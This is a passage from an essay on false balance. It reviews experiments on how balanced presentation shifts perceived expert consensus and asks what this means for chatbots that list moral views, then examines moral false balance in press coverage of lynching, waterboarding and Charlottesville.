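Koehler asked participants for their own opinions of the statement but used them only as a control in his other analyses. He doesn't report whether the comments changed those opinions. His studies therefore support a claim about perceived consensus, but they don't show whether anyone came to doubt the carbon tax.

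### Why two comments might outweigh a table

One of Koehler's four explanations is that people may neglect how the evidence in front of them was selected. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and drew conclusions about prison guards in general, even after learning that he was unusually cruel. A reader may likewise know that a dissenting economist belongs to a 2 per cent minority and still give his comment nearly as much weight as one from the majority.

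Two opposed comments may also lead readers to divide the experts into two camps. When people split a range of possibilities into two parts, their estimates drift towards half and half. Koehler suggested testing this by showing comments in proportion to the number of experts behind them, such as nine on one side and one on the other.

A third explanation is that conflict itself unsettles people. In earlier research, people who heard both sides of a legal case made more accurate predictions than people who heard only one side, but were less confident in them. If readers mistake their unease at the conflict for uncertainty in the whole field, reminding them that a journalist chose two people who disagree should reduce the effect.

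Koehler's last possible explanation was dilution, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information. He considered it the least likely, because two typical comments that did not conflict had not blurred the difference between the films the way the opposed comments had. But the group that read typical comments scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the result does not rule out dilution.

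These explanations matter for chatbots because they don't depend on the reader working out what the speaker meant, as the accounts of implied parity in the last section do. If seeing two options is enough to move readers towards an even split between them, a chatbot could mislead even a user who knows that it lists views automatically.

### News stories about vaccines and the climate

Newspaper articles rarely give an exact count of experts, and neither did the studies that imitated them more closely. In one of the first, *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke used articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Some articles gave only the expert view that there is no link, and others also reported claims that there is one. According to Koehler's summary of this study and later ones, readers of the balanced articles thought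 experts were more divided and less certain.

Two other studies in Koehler's review found less consistent effects. Corbett and Durfee (2004) gave people a news article about a scientific result. Mentioning other research with the opposite result changed how certain readers thought the science was, but including a comment from a scientist who disagreed had no reliable effect. Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave people pairs of articles that either agreed with or contradicted each other. Reading contradictory articles made people see one issue as more uncertain and the other as less uncertain. Koehler called the evidence available in 2016 "somewhat slim", and these two results are a reason not to assume that every pair of opposing quotations misleads readers.

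Megan Imundo and David Rapp later separated the effect of the dissenting view from the effect of pairing it with the expert one. In the three experiments on climate change in their paper *When fairness is flawed* (2021), reading a contrarian's view made people perceive less consensus among experts, whether or not a climate scientist's view accompanied it. It didn't matter whether the contrarian had relevant expertise. The scientist's view did not undo the contrarian's effect, which fits Levy's argument about second guests.

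In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp said that false balance may lead people to doubt that a consensus exists, become confused about what is true, or choose the more comforting of the two views because somebody has offered it. He added that people tend to believe what they can easily recall, so a claim may later seem more credible just because they have heard it before. The last two effects would influence readers' own views even if they never thought about what experts believe.

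### Whether readers change their own minds

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment that measured perceived consensus and personal views in the same people. A survey company selected 714 participants to resemble the American population in age, gender and income, and they were randomly assigned to five groups of about 143. One group read no article. The other four read a mock news article in which scientists presented research supporting human-caused warming, and contrarian scientists then rejected it and offered other explanations. Three of those four groups had first read something meant to protect them against misinformation.

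Comparing the group that read nothing with the group that read only the article shows the effect of false balance. The last column below is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | No article | Balanced article | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived share of climate scientists who agree | 68.9% | 63.5% | 0.24 |
| Acceptance of human-caused warming | 3.40 | 3.25 | 0.17 |
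| Share of climate trends attributed to people | 50.7% | 47.0% | 0.14 |
| Support for climate policy | 3.55 | 3.50 | 0.06 |

Only the fall in perceived consensus was statistically significant, and only just. The balanced article may still have affected people's own views, because a study with groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, and every difference in the table is smaller than that. The differences also all go in the same direction. The article probably had a small effect on what people thought scientists believed and an even smaller effect, possibly zero, on their own views.

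Cook and colleagues cite an experiment by McCright and others in which balanced articles lowered acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. Misinformation had the most effect on conservatives and none on liberals. In Cook and colleagues' own experiment, perceived consensus fell most among strong supporters of free markets. Perhaps people who are shown a second opinion feel free to believe what already suits them, which would fit Rapp's remark about the more comforting view.

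Some climate researchers call perceived consensus a "gateway belief" because they think changes in it lead to changes in other attitudes. If they are right, a reader who lowers their estimate of scientific agreement should eventually believe less strongly too, but only by a fraction of the original change. The effect may be far larger for someone who reads balanced stories every week for years than for someone who reads one in an experiment, but none of these studies ran long enough to find out.

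### Telling readers where the evidence lies

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence telling readers which side most of the evidence or expert opinion supports. Sharon Dunwoody recommended in 2005 that reporters keep both points of view and also say where most experts think the truth lies.

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether telling people where most experts stand offsets the effect of balanced presentation. In Koehler's studies, everyone had the exact numbers and the comments still distorted people's impressions. Imundo and Rapp found that when people read a weight-of-evidence statement after the contrarian's arguments, their perception of consensus and their own belief did not fall, and sometimes rose. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, readers who first learned that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree put the figure at 86.1 per cent after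 reading the balanced article, compared with 68.9 per cent among people who had read nothing.

The conflict comes largely from the different comparison groups. Koehler compared people who had the numbers with people who had the numbers and two comments, and found that the comments did some harm. Cook and colleagues compared people who had the number and the article with people who had neither, and found that the number did much more good than the article did harm. They had no group that read the number without the article, so it is unknown how much higher than 86.1 per cent its estimates would have been. A statement about the evidence can therefore outweigh the harm of false balance without removing it entirely.

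The statement helps so much on climate change because most people's initial estimates of agreement are almost 30 points too low. There is less to correct when the audience already knows that nearly everyone agrees.

How a writer presents the weight of expert opinion also matters. Koehler reports that Kortenkamp and Basten (2015) described one expert as belonging to a small minority, without giving numbers, and that this didn't fully remove the effect of the opposing view. Dixon and others found that a numerical statement protected people's own beliefs about vaccines and autism better when it appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. A number alone is less persuasive than a person, and the photograph may offset that difference.

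Another approach is to warn readers beforehand. Cook and colleagues gave one group a text explaining how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public about the level of scientific agreement. The text didn't mention how many climate scientists agree. After reading the balanced article, this group put the consensus at 70.0 per cent, about the same as people who had read no article. They also trusted contrarian scientists less than unwarned readers did. This fits the earlier worked example, in which suspicion of the source removed most of the effect. But these readers had to be warned first, which suggests that many people don't start out suspicious.

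### Do moral beliefs move in the same way?

Balanced presentation might change moral beliefs less than beliefs about the climate, because people usually rely less on others for their moral beliefs. They also rarely think of moral questions as having experts whose opinions they could count. The relevant evidence is therefore research on how people respond to other people's moral opinions in general.

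Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?* (2012), studied whether people regard moral beliefs as facts or personal preferences. They found that the more agreement people perceive on a moral belief, the more objective they think it is. People who regarded a belief as objective were also less open to disagreement about it and harsher in judging those who disagreed.

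A chatbot answer that lists views may therefore have an effect that none of the climate studies measured. Suppose a user is certain that it was wrong to enslave people, and a chatbot lists views as though people were divided. The user will almost certainly still think slavery was wrong. But if the list makes the user think fewer people agree, the belief may start to seem more like a preference, and the user may find it harder to say that someone who defends slavery is mistaken. The same shift would probably be an improvement on an open moral question, because it would make people more tolerant of opponents who have good reasons.

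People also change their moral verdicts under social pressure. Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins (2013), in *Morality and conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had done so. Their participants judged moral dilemmas either alone or in a group of actors posing as fellow participants. They judged actions that people usually allow as less permissible when the actors objected, and actions that people usually condemn as more permissible when the actors approved.

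In *Opposing torture*, Nicholas Aramovich and colleagues (2012) exposed people who opposed torture to a majority that supported it. Those with stronger moral convictions about torture resisted the majority better. If this holds for chatbots, a list of opposing views should have the least effect on people's firmest moral beliefs, including those on many settled questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. The users at risk would be those who have no strong feelings about a question that has a clearly better answer.

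An answer that lists perspectives should also have a weaker effect than the groups in these experiments, because the list normally includes the reader's own view, while participants faced a group united against them. Asch found that conformity dropped sharply when even one other person in the room gave the right answer. For the same reason, a list may give more support to people whose view almost everyone rejects, since it shows them that others share it.

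An experiment on xenophobia suggests how balanced presentation could matter without changing anyone's mind. In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin report offering Americans money to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation around the time of the 2016 presidential election. Before the election, people were less willing to accept when they expected others to learn of their choice. Information that Donald Trump was popular where they lived made them more willing to accept publicly. People also judged someone who expressed a xenophobic view less harshly where that view was more popular. The information could have this effect without persuading anyone that the view was right, because people who already held it could expect less disapproval for saying so.

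A balanced list could work in the same way if it led users to think that a stigmatised view was common or respectable. It is not known whether it does. The experiment gave people information about how many others supported a candidate, but a chatbot that mentions a view usually doesn't say how many people hold it.

### When a chatbot supplies the balance

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, come closest to using a chatbot's balance as the experimental treatment. They built Infobot, which offered eight headlines about climate change, four with mainstream views and four with alternative ones. Two of the alternative articles described a secret agenda and two criticized supposed alarmism. Users clicked on headlines to read summaries of at least four articles. Infobot followed a script and, unlike current chatbots, didn't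 converse or write its own answers.

The first study began with 311 Americans and kept 177 after removing those who had not used Infobot properly or whose answers fell outside the study's criteria. Of these, 84 scored high on a questionnaire about conspiracy theories in general and 93 scored low. The high scorers trusted Infobot more, averaging 5.48 on a seven-point scale against 4.39 for the others, although the researchers had expected conspiracy believers to distrust a chatbot that contradicted them half the time. The two groups did not differ in their belief that people cause global warming, so the articles may not have contradicted the believers very much. A second study therefore compared 23 people who believed climate conspiracy theories with 35 who did not. The believers again trusted Infobot more, averaging 5.54 against 4.54.

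Dubey and her colleagues concluded that balanced chatbots could help to reduce polarisation. Their results don't show this, because the study didn't compare the balanced chatbot with an alternative or measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Participants had also read beforehand that news chatbots present "a balanced selection", which may have raised their opinion of the one they used.

The finding about trust could equally be cause for concern. People who hold a fringe view may like a source because it puts their view beside the mainstream one, and a trusted source lends more credibility to whatever it presents. Dubey made a similar point to the psychology news site PsyPost. She warned that placing the two sides together on climate change "risks creating a false equivalence", and that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation (Dolan, 2026, *News chatbots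 that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*).

Other experiments show that chatbots can change beliefs when they argue for one side. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* describes two experiments by Thomas Costello and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people explained a conspiracy theory they believed and a chatbot argued against it. Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025) describes a later study in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI, so the quality of the arguments apparently mattered more than who made them.

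Chatbots can persuade people to believe false claims as well as to doubt them. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The participants resemble people who ask a chatbot a moral question because they don't know the answer, and the experiment shows that a chatbot can lead such people astray. But the chatbot in the experiment argued for a false claim, which is a much stronger treatment than mentioning one.

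An experiment by Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) is closer to what a chatbot does when it answers by listing different views. Their chatbot prompted people who believed a conspiracy theory to reflect on its uncertainties, and they then believed it less strongly. People who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot also became less convinced. The method doesn't depend on the belief being false. If thinking about reasons for doubt weakens a conviction, a chatbot that emphasizes uncertainty in response to every moral question could also weaken convictions that deserve to be strong.

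### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares a balanced answer with a weighted one on a settled moral question, so the central claim against chatbots still rests on an analogy with climate news. An experiment could test the claim directly.

The researchers would choose several settled moral questions and several open ones, using a criterion they had published in advance. Many people would have to be unsure about the settled questions, since firmly held beliefs would hardly move whatever the chatbot did.

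Each participant would then ask a chatbot one of the questions and receive one of these replies:

- a listing answer that describes two views at equal length
- the same list with an added sentence saying which view has the better reasons behind it
- a verdict with its reasons and no list
- a reply on an unrelated subject, for comparison

If the list were identical in the first two replies, comparing them would show the effect of the added sentence. On open questions, that sentence would say that careful people disagree for good reasons.

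Afterwards, participants would give their own verdict and say how confident they were in it. They would estimate how many people in general agree, and how many of those who have studied the question closely. They would also say whether there is a correct answer, to detect the effect Goodwin and Darley found, and whether they would be willing to defend the weaker view in public. They would then say how reasonable the chatbot seemed to consider each view. This last question is the most direct test of whether a list implies parity, but no study described here asks it. If readers of the bare list say that the chatbot was simply avoiding the question, they have not taken the list to mean that it considers the views equally reasonable.

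The study would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the balanced article's effect on perceived consensus (0.24 standard deviations). It would need about 540 to detect an effect of 0.17, the size of the fall in people's own acceptance of climate change. Showing that a list does more harm on settled questions than on open ones would take roughly twice as many people in each group, because it means comparing two differences.

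If false balance affects beliefs about morality as it does beliefs about climate change, readers of the bare list should perceive less agreement on the settled questions than people who read about something else, and the added sentence should reverse most of that effect. If users already discount what a chatbot lists, the bare list should change nothing. Or the bare list might improve people's judgment, because users who see the weaker view set out can tell for themselves that it is weak. The researchers should question some participants again weeks later, since Rapp's work on memory suggests that people may remember the weaker view and forget the added sentence.

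## Moral false balance in news reporting before chatbots

Critics accused newspapers of false balance on moral subjects long before chatbots answered moral questions. Their main American examples are lynching in the 1890s, the waterboarding of prisoners after 2001 and the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. In making this accusation, critics often conflate factual and moral complaints.

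Suppose a video shows that a police officer struck a protester first. A reporter who writes only that each man blames the other creates a false balance about the facts, because the video shows who struck first. Another reporter reports that the officer struck first but gives the protester's bad temper as much space as the blow. Her facts are right, but she can be criticized for making the two men look equally to blame.

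### Where reporters think balance applies

Reporters have never balanced every moral question. When they cover a kidnapping, for example, they don't look for someone to defend kidnappers. The press scholar Daniel Hallin explained this pattern in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on coverage of Vietnam, with a diagram of one circle inside another. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, which holds whatever journalists assume everyone agrees on, so they feel no need to quote an opposing view. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which holds election contests and the issues that established politicians recognise as issues. Outside the ring is the sphere of deviance, which holds people and views that journalists and the political mainstream think unworthy of a hearing. Reporters leave these out or present them as unacceptable.

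The balance norm applies only to disputes in the ring of legitimate controversy. Entman's definition assumes that somebody has already decided which disputes are significant and which spokespersons are legitimate. Jay Rosen's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009) argued that journalists make these decisions constantly, mostly without noticing, and so can't defend them. His example was the interview programme *Meet the Press*, which had invited a correspondent from the Christian Broadcasting Network but never the left-wing broadcaster Amy Goodman. Rosen thought that journalists took their sense of what was agreed from political insiders in Washington, and that this led many of them to treat the case for invading Iraq as consensus and its opponents as deviant.

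A reporter who stops balancing can also make a moral mistake. Jensen (1992), in *Fighting Objectivity*, examined the language of newspapers during the 1991 Gulf War, when he was a copy editor in St. Paul and openly opposed the war. Reporters wrote of Iraqi "atrocities" in Kuwait. After the Iraqis left, Kuwaitis attacked Palestinians whom they accused of collaborating, and the papers reported cigarette burns, torn-out fingernails and execution-style shootings. Jensen never found the word "atrocity" applied to these acts, and one *New York Times* story attributed them to anger and a desire for revenge. He gave examples rather than counts, but in those examples the papers reported the facts about both sides and described them in different moral terms.

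In Hallin's terms, accusing a newspaper of moral false balance means saying that it has put a question in the ring of controversy that belongs outside it. A 2006 quarrel over coverage of homosexuality is a clear example. The blog GetReligion, which criticises press coverage of religion, quoted a writer who held that journalists can and should judge the views of the people they cover, and that the views of "homophobes" were not as legitimate as those of people who preach tolerance. In *How to be fair to homophobes* (2006), the blog replied that a large percentage of readers held the views newsrooms were dismissing, and that those readers noticed.

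Hallin's diagram explains why the two sides quarrelled, but it can't show which was right. It records what journalists treat as agreed, which has sometimes been false or cruel.

### Lynching in the 1890s

The chapter on balance in Mindich's *Just the Facts* (1998), a history of objectivity in American journalism, centers on Ida B. Wells, a Black journalist from Memphis who investigated lynchings. At the peak of lynching, white mobs killed more than a thousand African Americans in five years. Mindich said on the podcast Scene on the Radio (2020) that mainstream white newspapers covered these killings with "all the trappings of objectivity".

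*The dark history of how false balance journalism enabled lynching*, an article by the liberal news site ThinkProgress, gives several examples of lynching reports from the *New York Times*. One report stated that two men "were hanged last night" and that "their crime was the murder of Mr. Benson Blake". Another said that a mob in Jasper, Alabama, had lynched a man who "attempted to assault two white women". The reports calmly described each killing and the reason given for it. None said "allegedly", although no court had convicted the men.

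The *Times* also got facts wrong about Thomas Moss, a friend of Wells whom a Memphis mob murdered in 1892. It called him "Theodore" and repeated the mob's claim that he and two other men had ambushed and shot four deputy sheriffs. According to Wells, the three men owned a grocery that was taking customers from a white-owned shop. A white mob gathered outside and fired into the store, and the people inside fired back, wounding the attackers whom the *Times* called deputies. The mob later dragged the three men from jail and shot them.

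Wells found similar errors elsewhere. The Associated Press had reported that one lynched man had raped a seven-year-old girl. Wells established that she was seventeen and that people had found her in the man's own cabin, which suggested a consensual relationship. A *Times* correspondent who disliked Wells's work felt sure that some of her claims were untrue, but conceded that her sensational charges were "unhappily true in the main".

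These reports gave only the killers' account of what the dead man had done. A reporter who honestly followed the balance norm would also have asked the victim's family or friends for their account, and readers would have learned that somebody disputed the charge. ThinkProgress is therefore only partly right to blame balance.

In its stories on lynchings, the *Times* set the murder of a prisoner against the rape or murder he had supposedly committed, and left readers to weigh the two wrongs. Its editorials did much the same, condemning lynching as an offence against legal procedure while claiming that Black men were especially prone to rape. As a remedy, the paper proposed executing convicted rapists and speeding up the courts.

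This moral balance depended on the false facts. If Moss's offence was running a successful shop, there was nothing to weigh against the wrong of killing him. Wells chose to dispute the facts. "Prove your man guilty, first," she wrote, and she told her readers that they could hang and burn him afterwards if they had concluded that civilisation demanded it. She obviously did not think it did, but she could show that the accusations were false without first persuading white readers that it is wrong for a mob to kill a guilty man.

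Some evidence from individuals, though not from an experiment, suggests that the coverage misled people. Before Moss's death, Wells herself had accepted that lynching, though unlawful, punished real crimes, and that "perhaps the brute deserved death anyhow". Frederick Douglass, the most famous Black campaigner of the century, had also believed that the accusations were often true. They may have picked up the idea from white opinion, but newspapers were one of the main ways that opinion reached them.

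The Centre for Free Expression's *What Ida B. Wells Can Teach Journalists* (2023) argues that reporting can begin in political passion and have political aims but still require impartiality. Wells wanted to end lynching, and she went to the places where it happened to find out whether the accused men had done what the mobs claimed.

### Waterboarding and the word "torture"

Mindich worked from examples, while four Harvard students measured the coverage of a later case. In *Torture at Times*, Desai, Pineda and colleagues (2010) examined how the four American newspapers with the highest daily circulation described waterboarding, the practice of deliberately making a prisoner feel that he is drowning. They searched for the word and its older synonyms, such as "water cure", and got 14,589 results. After they removed articles about municipal water boards, passing metaphors, reviews and readers'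 letters, 668 remained.

They then classified what each newspaper said in its own voice. An article might call the practice torture, imply that it was, use another condemning word such as "inhuman", use a softer one such as "harsh" or "controversial", or describe it without comment. Quotations from people who called it torture went in a separate category. In the final test, independent checkers agreed with the original coding at least 83 per cent of the time in every category.

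| Newspaper (news articles only) | Period | Called it torture or implied it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1901–1925 | 10 of 84 | 12% |
| *New York Times* | 1931–1999 | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| *New York Times* | 2002–2008 | 2 of 143 | 1% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 1935–2001 | 26 of 27 | 96% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 2006–2008 | 3 of 63 | 5% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 2005–2008 | 1 of 63 | 2% |
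| *USA Today* | 2004–2008 | 0 of 18 | 0% |

The change came when the public learned that the CIA had waterboarded prisoners. The *New York Times* began to favour "harsh" in its news stories. In 30 of the 66 articles where it used a softer word, it also quoted somebody who called the practice torture. Those 30 articles applied the he-said/she-said form that Simion criticised to the choice of a single word.

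In its defence, the *Times* told the students that the issue was contentious and that it had not wanted to prejudge it, as Desai reported in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Newspapers and Waterboarding*. The paper's public editor at the time, Clark Hoyt, suggested that journalists should not decide a question that the country was still debating. Desai's interviewer raised a better defence, which she had heard from many editors, that a plain description of the procedure shows readers how horrible it is without any adjective. Of the 41 *Times* articles from 2002 to 2008 that described the practice without comment, this defence covers at least those that described it fully, but it doesn't cover the 65 articles that used a milder adjective.

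Word choice also depended on which country an article was about. The *New York Times* called waterboarding torture, or implied it, in 28 of 33 articles about other countries and in 16 of 208 about the United States. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in 21 of 23 articles about other countries and in 9 of 79 about the United States. Even in the later years, one of the two *New York Times* articles that used the word was about Chile, and the only one in the *Wall Street Journal* was about communist East Germany.

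Desai and colleagues' own counts contradict their claim that the press had agreed for almost a century that waterboarding was torture. The *New York Times* seldom used the word "torture" in the years after 1901, when American soldiers were using the "water cure" on Filipino prisoners. In the *Los Angeles Times*, 7 of the first 11 articles about it called it torture, but from late May 1902 only 1 of the next 32 did. Excluding the war on terror, 15 of 75 *New York Times* articles on American waterboarding used or implied the word, still far below the rate for waterboarding by foreigners.

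The newspapers may have avoided the word because Americans were responsible, or because American politicians were disputing it, which would put the question in Hallin's sphere of legitimate controversy. The counts can't separate these explanations, since the two conditions usually occurred together. Either way, a government could get a milder description of its own conduct by contesting the word.

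Editorial pages differed from news coverage. From 2005 to 2008, the *New York Times* called the practice torture in 11 of 20 editorials, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages did so in 1 of 38 pieces. News reports had used the same word for decades, which is odd if newspapers were simply leaving the judgment to their opinion pages.

The *Times* reversed its policy on the word "torture" in August 2014. Its executive editor, Dean Baquet, defended the old policy by saying that the situation had been "murky" and that the word had a specialised legal meaning, The American Prospect reported in a critical article. Democracy Now! quoted the new policy, which was to use the word when the paper knew for sure that interrogators had "inflicted pain on a prisoner in an effort to get information". Baquet also said that nobody now faced prosecution, so the debate had moved from the legal term to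 whether the methods worked.

His new test is factual, so a reporter can apply it without deciding whether torture is ever justified. Someone could accept that waterboarding is torture and still defend it as a way of preventing an attack. The false balance was over whether waterboarding should be described as torture. But that description matters morally, because most people who hear that their government tortured someone think it has a lot to justify. By withholding the word, the newspapers made the moral question look more evenly balanced than the facts suggested.

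### Charlottesville

On 12 August 2017, white supremacist groups marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, shouting Nazi slogans. A 32-year-old woman died in the violence and at least 19 other people were injured. President Trump said there had been aggression on "many sides" and that there were "fine people" on the supremacists' side.

The Prindle Institute's *Charlottesville and the Dangers of False Equivalence* describes false equivalence as treating one shared feature as the only one that matters. The writer William F. Buckley once mocked this reasoning by saying it would equate a man who pushes an old lady into the path of a bus with one who pushes her out of it, because both push old ladies around. The claim that some counter-protesters at Charlottesville were aggressive may well be true, but the moral comparison it invites is still badly wrong.

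Even this case involves a factual dispute over whether any "fine people" were there. Trump's defenders point out that he said he did not mean the neo-Nazis and white nationalists. It is also a weak example of false balance in the press, because Trump, not the press, drew the false equivalence. The *New York Times* and *The Atlantic* published articles explaining how the groups differed.

### The argument over moral clarity

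In June 2020, during protests over police violence against Black Americans, the reporter Wesley Lowery argued in the *New York Times* that white reporters and their mostly white bosses had decided almost alone what counted as objective truth. He wanted newsrooms to adopt "moral clarity". When politicians used racist stereotypes, for instance, he thought reporters should say so "with clear language and unburied evidence".

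Many people took this as an attack on objectivity. Lowery, in *A Test of the News*, answered that nobody was arguing against verification or open inquiry, and that he objected to how newsrooms applied the principle. Under his proposal, a reporter would have to show that a politician had used a stereotype and that it was a racist one, and the label would rest on that evidence. Baquet's test for torture is similar.

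Defenders of objectivity worry about reporters whose convictions are firmer than their evidence. In 2016 Liz Spayd, then public editor of the *New York Times*, wrote that people who complained of false balance really wanted journalists to "apply their own moral and ideological judgments" to the presidential candidates. If reporters decided that Hillary Clinton's private email server mattered less than Donald Trump's conduct, she asked, would they stop covering the emails? ThinkProgress replied that reporters already make such judgments whenever they choose a story. Editors treat a politician's affair as news, but usually not his marriage, because they think infidelity deserves scrutiny. This shows that news can't be free of moral judgment, but Spayd could answer that newsrooms should still minimize it.

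The other defences are practical. The historian David Greenberg sees objectivity as a safeguard against partisanship. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *Times*, fears that reporters with a political goal will struggle with facts that work against it. Gelbspan defended balance on social issues for much the same reason. The lynching case supports these defences to some extent, since the *Times* of the 1890s was confident in its moral views.

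The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *The journalists' trilemma*, accepts much of Lowery's case but thinks it involves a trade-off. Journalists want to report the truth, work with moral clarity and serve the whole public, and he doubts that they can fully do all three at once. The *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* pursue truth with opposite kinds of moral clarity, and each puts off part of the public. The BBC and Reuters pursue truth for everybody but can seem obtuse about divisive moral issues. Jingoistic war coverage offers moral clarity to the whole public but abandons truth, so Nielsen no longer considers it journalism. He noted that only 13 per cent of Americans on the political right trusted most news most of the time, and asked how they would react if reporters routinely called them and their politicians racists.

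The conflict arises only when the public is divided, since a newspaper can condemn child murder without losing readers. It is hard to resolve when one answer to a moral question is clearly better but much of the audience rejects it, as white readers in the 1890s would have rejected Wells. Nobody in this dispute has tested Nielsen's prediction about trust, and an audience with so little trust may not have much left to lose.

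In *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity* (2026), the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan and the *Washington Post* reporter Clara Ence Morse treat objectivity as a value that newsrooms pursue by following certain principles. Under the "just the facts" principle, a story should report events without interpreting them. Positional neutrality forbids favouring one side of a political debate, and dispassionate rhetoric forbids language likely to stir the reader's emotions. If a government published bad employment figures, a story would break the first principle by claiming without evidence that government policy had caused them, the second by urging readers to vote for the opposition, and the third by calling the figures a disaster.

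Jagannathan and Ence Morse argue that neutrality and avoiding interpretation are useful rules of thumb, but that reporters who treat them as requirements fail to inform citizens or hold the powerful to account. Avoiding interpretation pushes reporters towards official sources, whose statements look like plain facts. Strict neutrality rewards politicians who argue in bad faith. They cite a *New York Times* story on Trump's first impeachment that used the phrase "both sides" four times and mostly avoided the facts behind the charges.

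Their argument about emotional language applies most directly to moral verdicts. Words such as "murder" and "lie" both describe facts and condemn. A writer who replaces them with milder words still affects the reader's emotions, by dulling them. Police departments and newspapers use "officer-involved shooting" almost only when an officer has shot somebody, yet the phrase hides who fired. The reports that men "were hanged" hid the mob's role in the same way.

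Jagannathan and Ence Morse abandon strict neutrality, but they do not ask reporters to judge policies. They think journalists should protect the conditions under which citizens can argue and judge their leaders. When covering a national health insurance scheme, in their view, a reporter should check each side's factual claims, bring out the values behind them and expose any lobbyists paying for the arguments, then leave the choice to citizens. Reporters may call an extremist party extremist, but should not make defeating it their aim, because that would tempt them to hide its opponents' faults.

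It is hard to tell which judgments protect democratic argument and which take part in it. Jagannathan and Ence Morse admit that deciding what citizens need to know requires a "potentially controversial" account of democratic life. Their standard supports saying plainly when politicians lie, since citizens can't otherwise hold them to account. It gives much less guidance about euthanasia, because neither side of that debate necessarily threatens democracy.

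### Verdicts that rest on facts and verdicts that don't

A newsroom can therefore make some moral judgments without claiming special moral insight. If it has published its definition of torture and has good evidence that an interrogator's actions meet it, it can call them torture. If an official denies it, the newsroom should report the denial but keep the word. Most of the strongest examples of moral false balance are of this kind. Once a reporter has established that Moss was defending his shop, or that a prisoner was held down and made to feel that he was drowning, much of the apparent balance disappears.

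The harder charge of false balance concerns people who agree on the facts but disagree about what is right. GetReligion's quarrel over homosexuality comes closest to this charge, and the rest of the dispute barely addresses it. Lowery asked for labels backed by evidence, and Jagannathan and Ence Morse leave the choice between competing visions of society to the public. None of them argues that a news story should tell readers whether abortion is wrong. Their restraint doesn't show that moral questions have no better or worse answers, because their reasons for it concern a reporter's job.

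A newsroom also can't tell which moral questions are settled by looking at what its own circle agrees on. In the 1890s, that method would have led it to accept that most lynched men deserved to die, and in the 2000s it made the long-standing description of waterboarding as torture seem controversial. Both mistakes favoured people the newspaper's readers were likely to sympathise with. Any test for whether a moral question is settled has to correct for that sympathy, so it can't rely only on how many of the people applying it agree.

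## How to tell whether a moral question has a clearly better answer

Critics of climate coverage could compare it with the IPCC's reports. A critic who accuses a chatbot of false balance about slavery or abortion needs a moral standard to compare its answers with. The opinion of the critic's own circle isn't an adequate standard, because the newspapers of the 1890s relied on the opinion of theirs.

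### The standard for science

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has tried to state the standard for science reporting exactly. He begins with two ideals that journalists hold, the balance norm and the ideal of reporting the most reliable hypotheses and leaving out the unreliable ones. Gerken thinks both are too crude, whereas many critics of false balance would give up only the first. A reporter who left out every hypothesis without a reliable basis could not cover a promising new idea until somebody had tested it. She would also ignore rival explanations that good scientists check for, and problems noticed by minorities who lack the money to study them.

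Gerken's solution ties both ideals to scientific justification, meaning the evidence and methods behind a claim. On questions that science can investigate, this justification is more reliable than any other. It also comes in degrees, and scientists can put it into words. A reporter can therefore present opposing hypotheses and show what kind of justification each has and how strong it is. He calls this epistemically balanced reporting. It doesn't require a second view in every story, so an article about the movement of continents can ignore people who think the earth is flat.

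One of his examples is a CNN story about a large study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It called the supposed link with autism a myth, explained that Andrew Wakefield had misrepresented information about the 12 children in his study, and quoted an expert who counted 17 earlier studies in seven countries. Readers learned about both positions and why one had been discredited.

A weight-of-evidence statement often tells readers how many experts agree. Gerken would rather explain why they agree, for instance by saying that a randomised trial supports a claim and that such trials are good evidence. He worries that some readers take a count of experts as a sign of partisanship. Nobody had tested his principle directly when he proposed it, but he cites a study by Wood and Porter of 10,100 people and 52 divisive topics. People in the study mostly accepted factual information even when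 it went against their politics.

It is harder to do the same for moral questions. When a reader asked the website AskPhilosophers what balanced coverage would look like, Peter Lipton thought that science at least offers some principles, such as the weight of evidence or of qualified opinion, but he found it difficult even to work out what balance means in politics (Lipton and Kind, 2005). Moral arguments share two of the features Gerken relies on, since some are stronger than others and people can explain them. But there is no method for answering moral questions that everyone recognises as the most reliable.

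### What to do about warming

Critics of climate coverage ran into this difficulty. As well as articles on the causes of climate change, Boykoff and Boykoff examined 367 articles about what governments should do. Of these, 287 (78 per cent) gave roughly equal attention to proposals ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory, 41 (11 per cent) favoured caution and voluntary measures, and 39 (11 per cent) favoured immediate and mandatory action. Boykoff and Boykoff counted the balanced articles as biased because, in their view, scientists had agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary.

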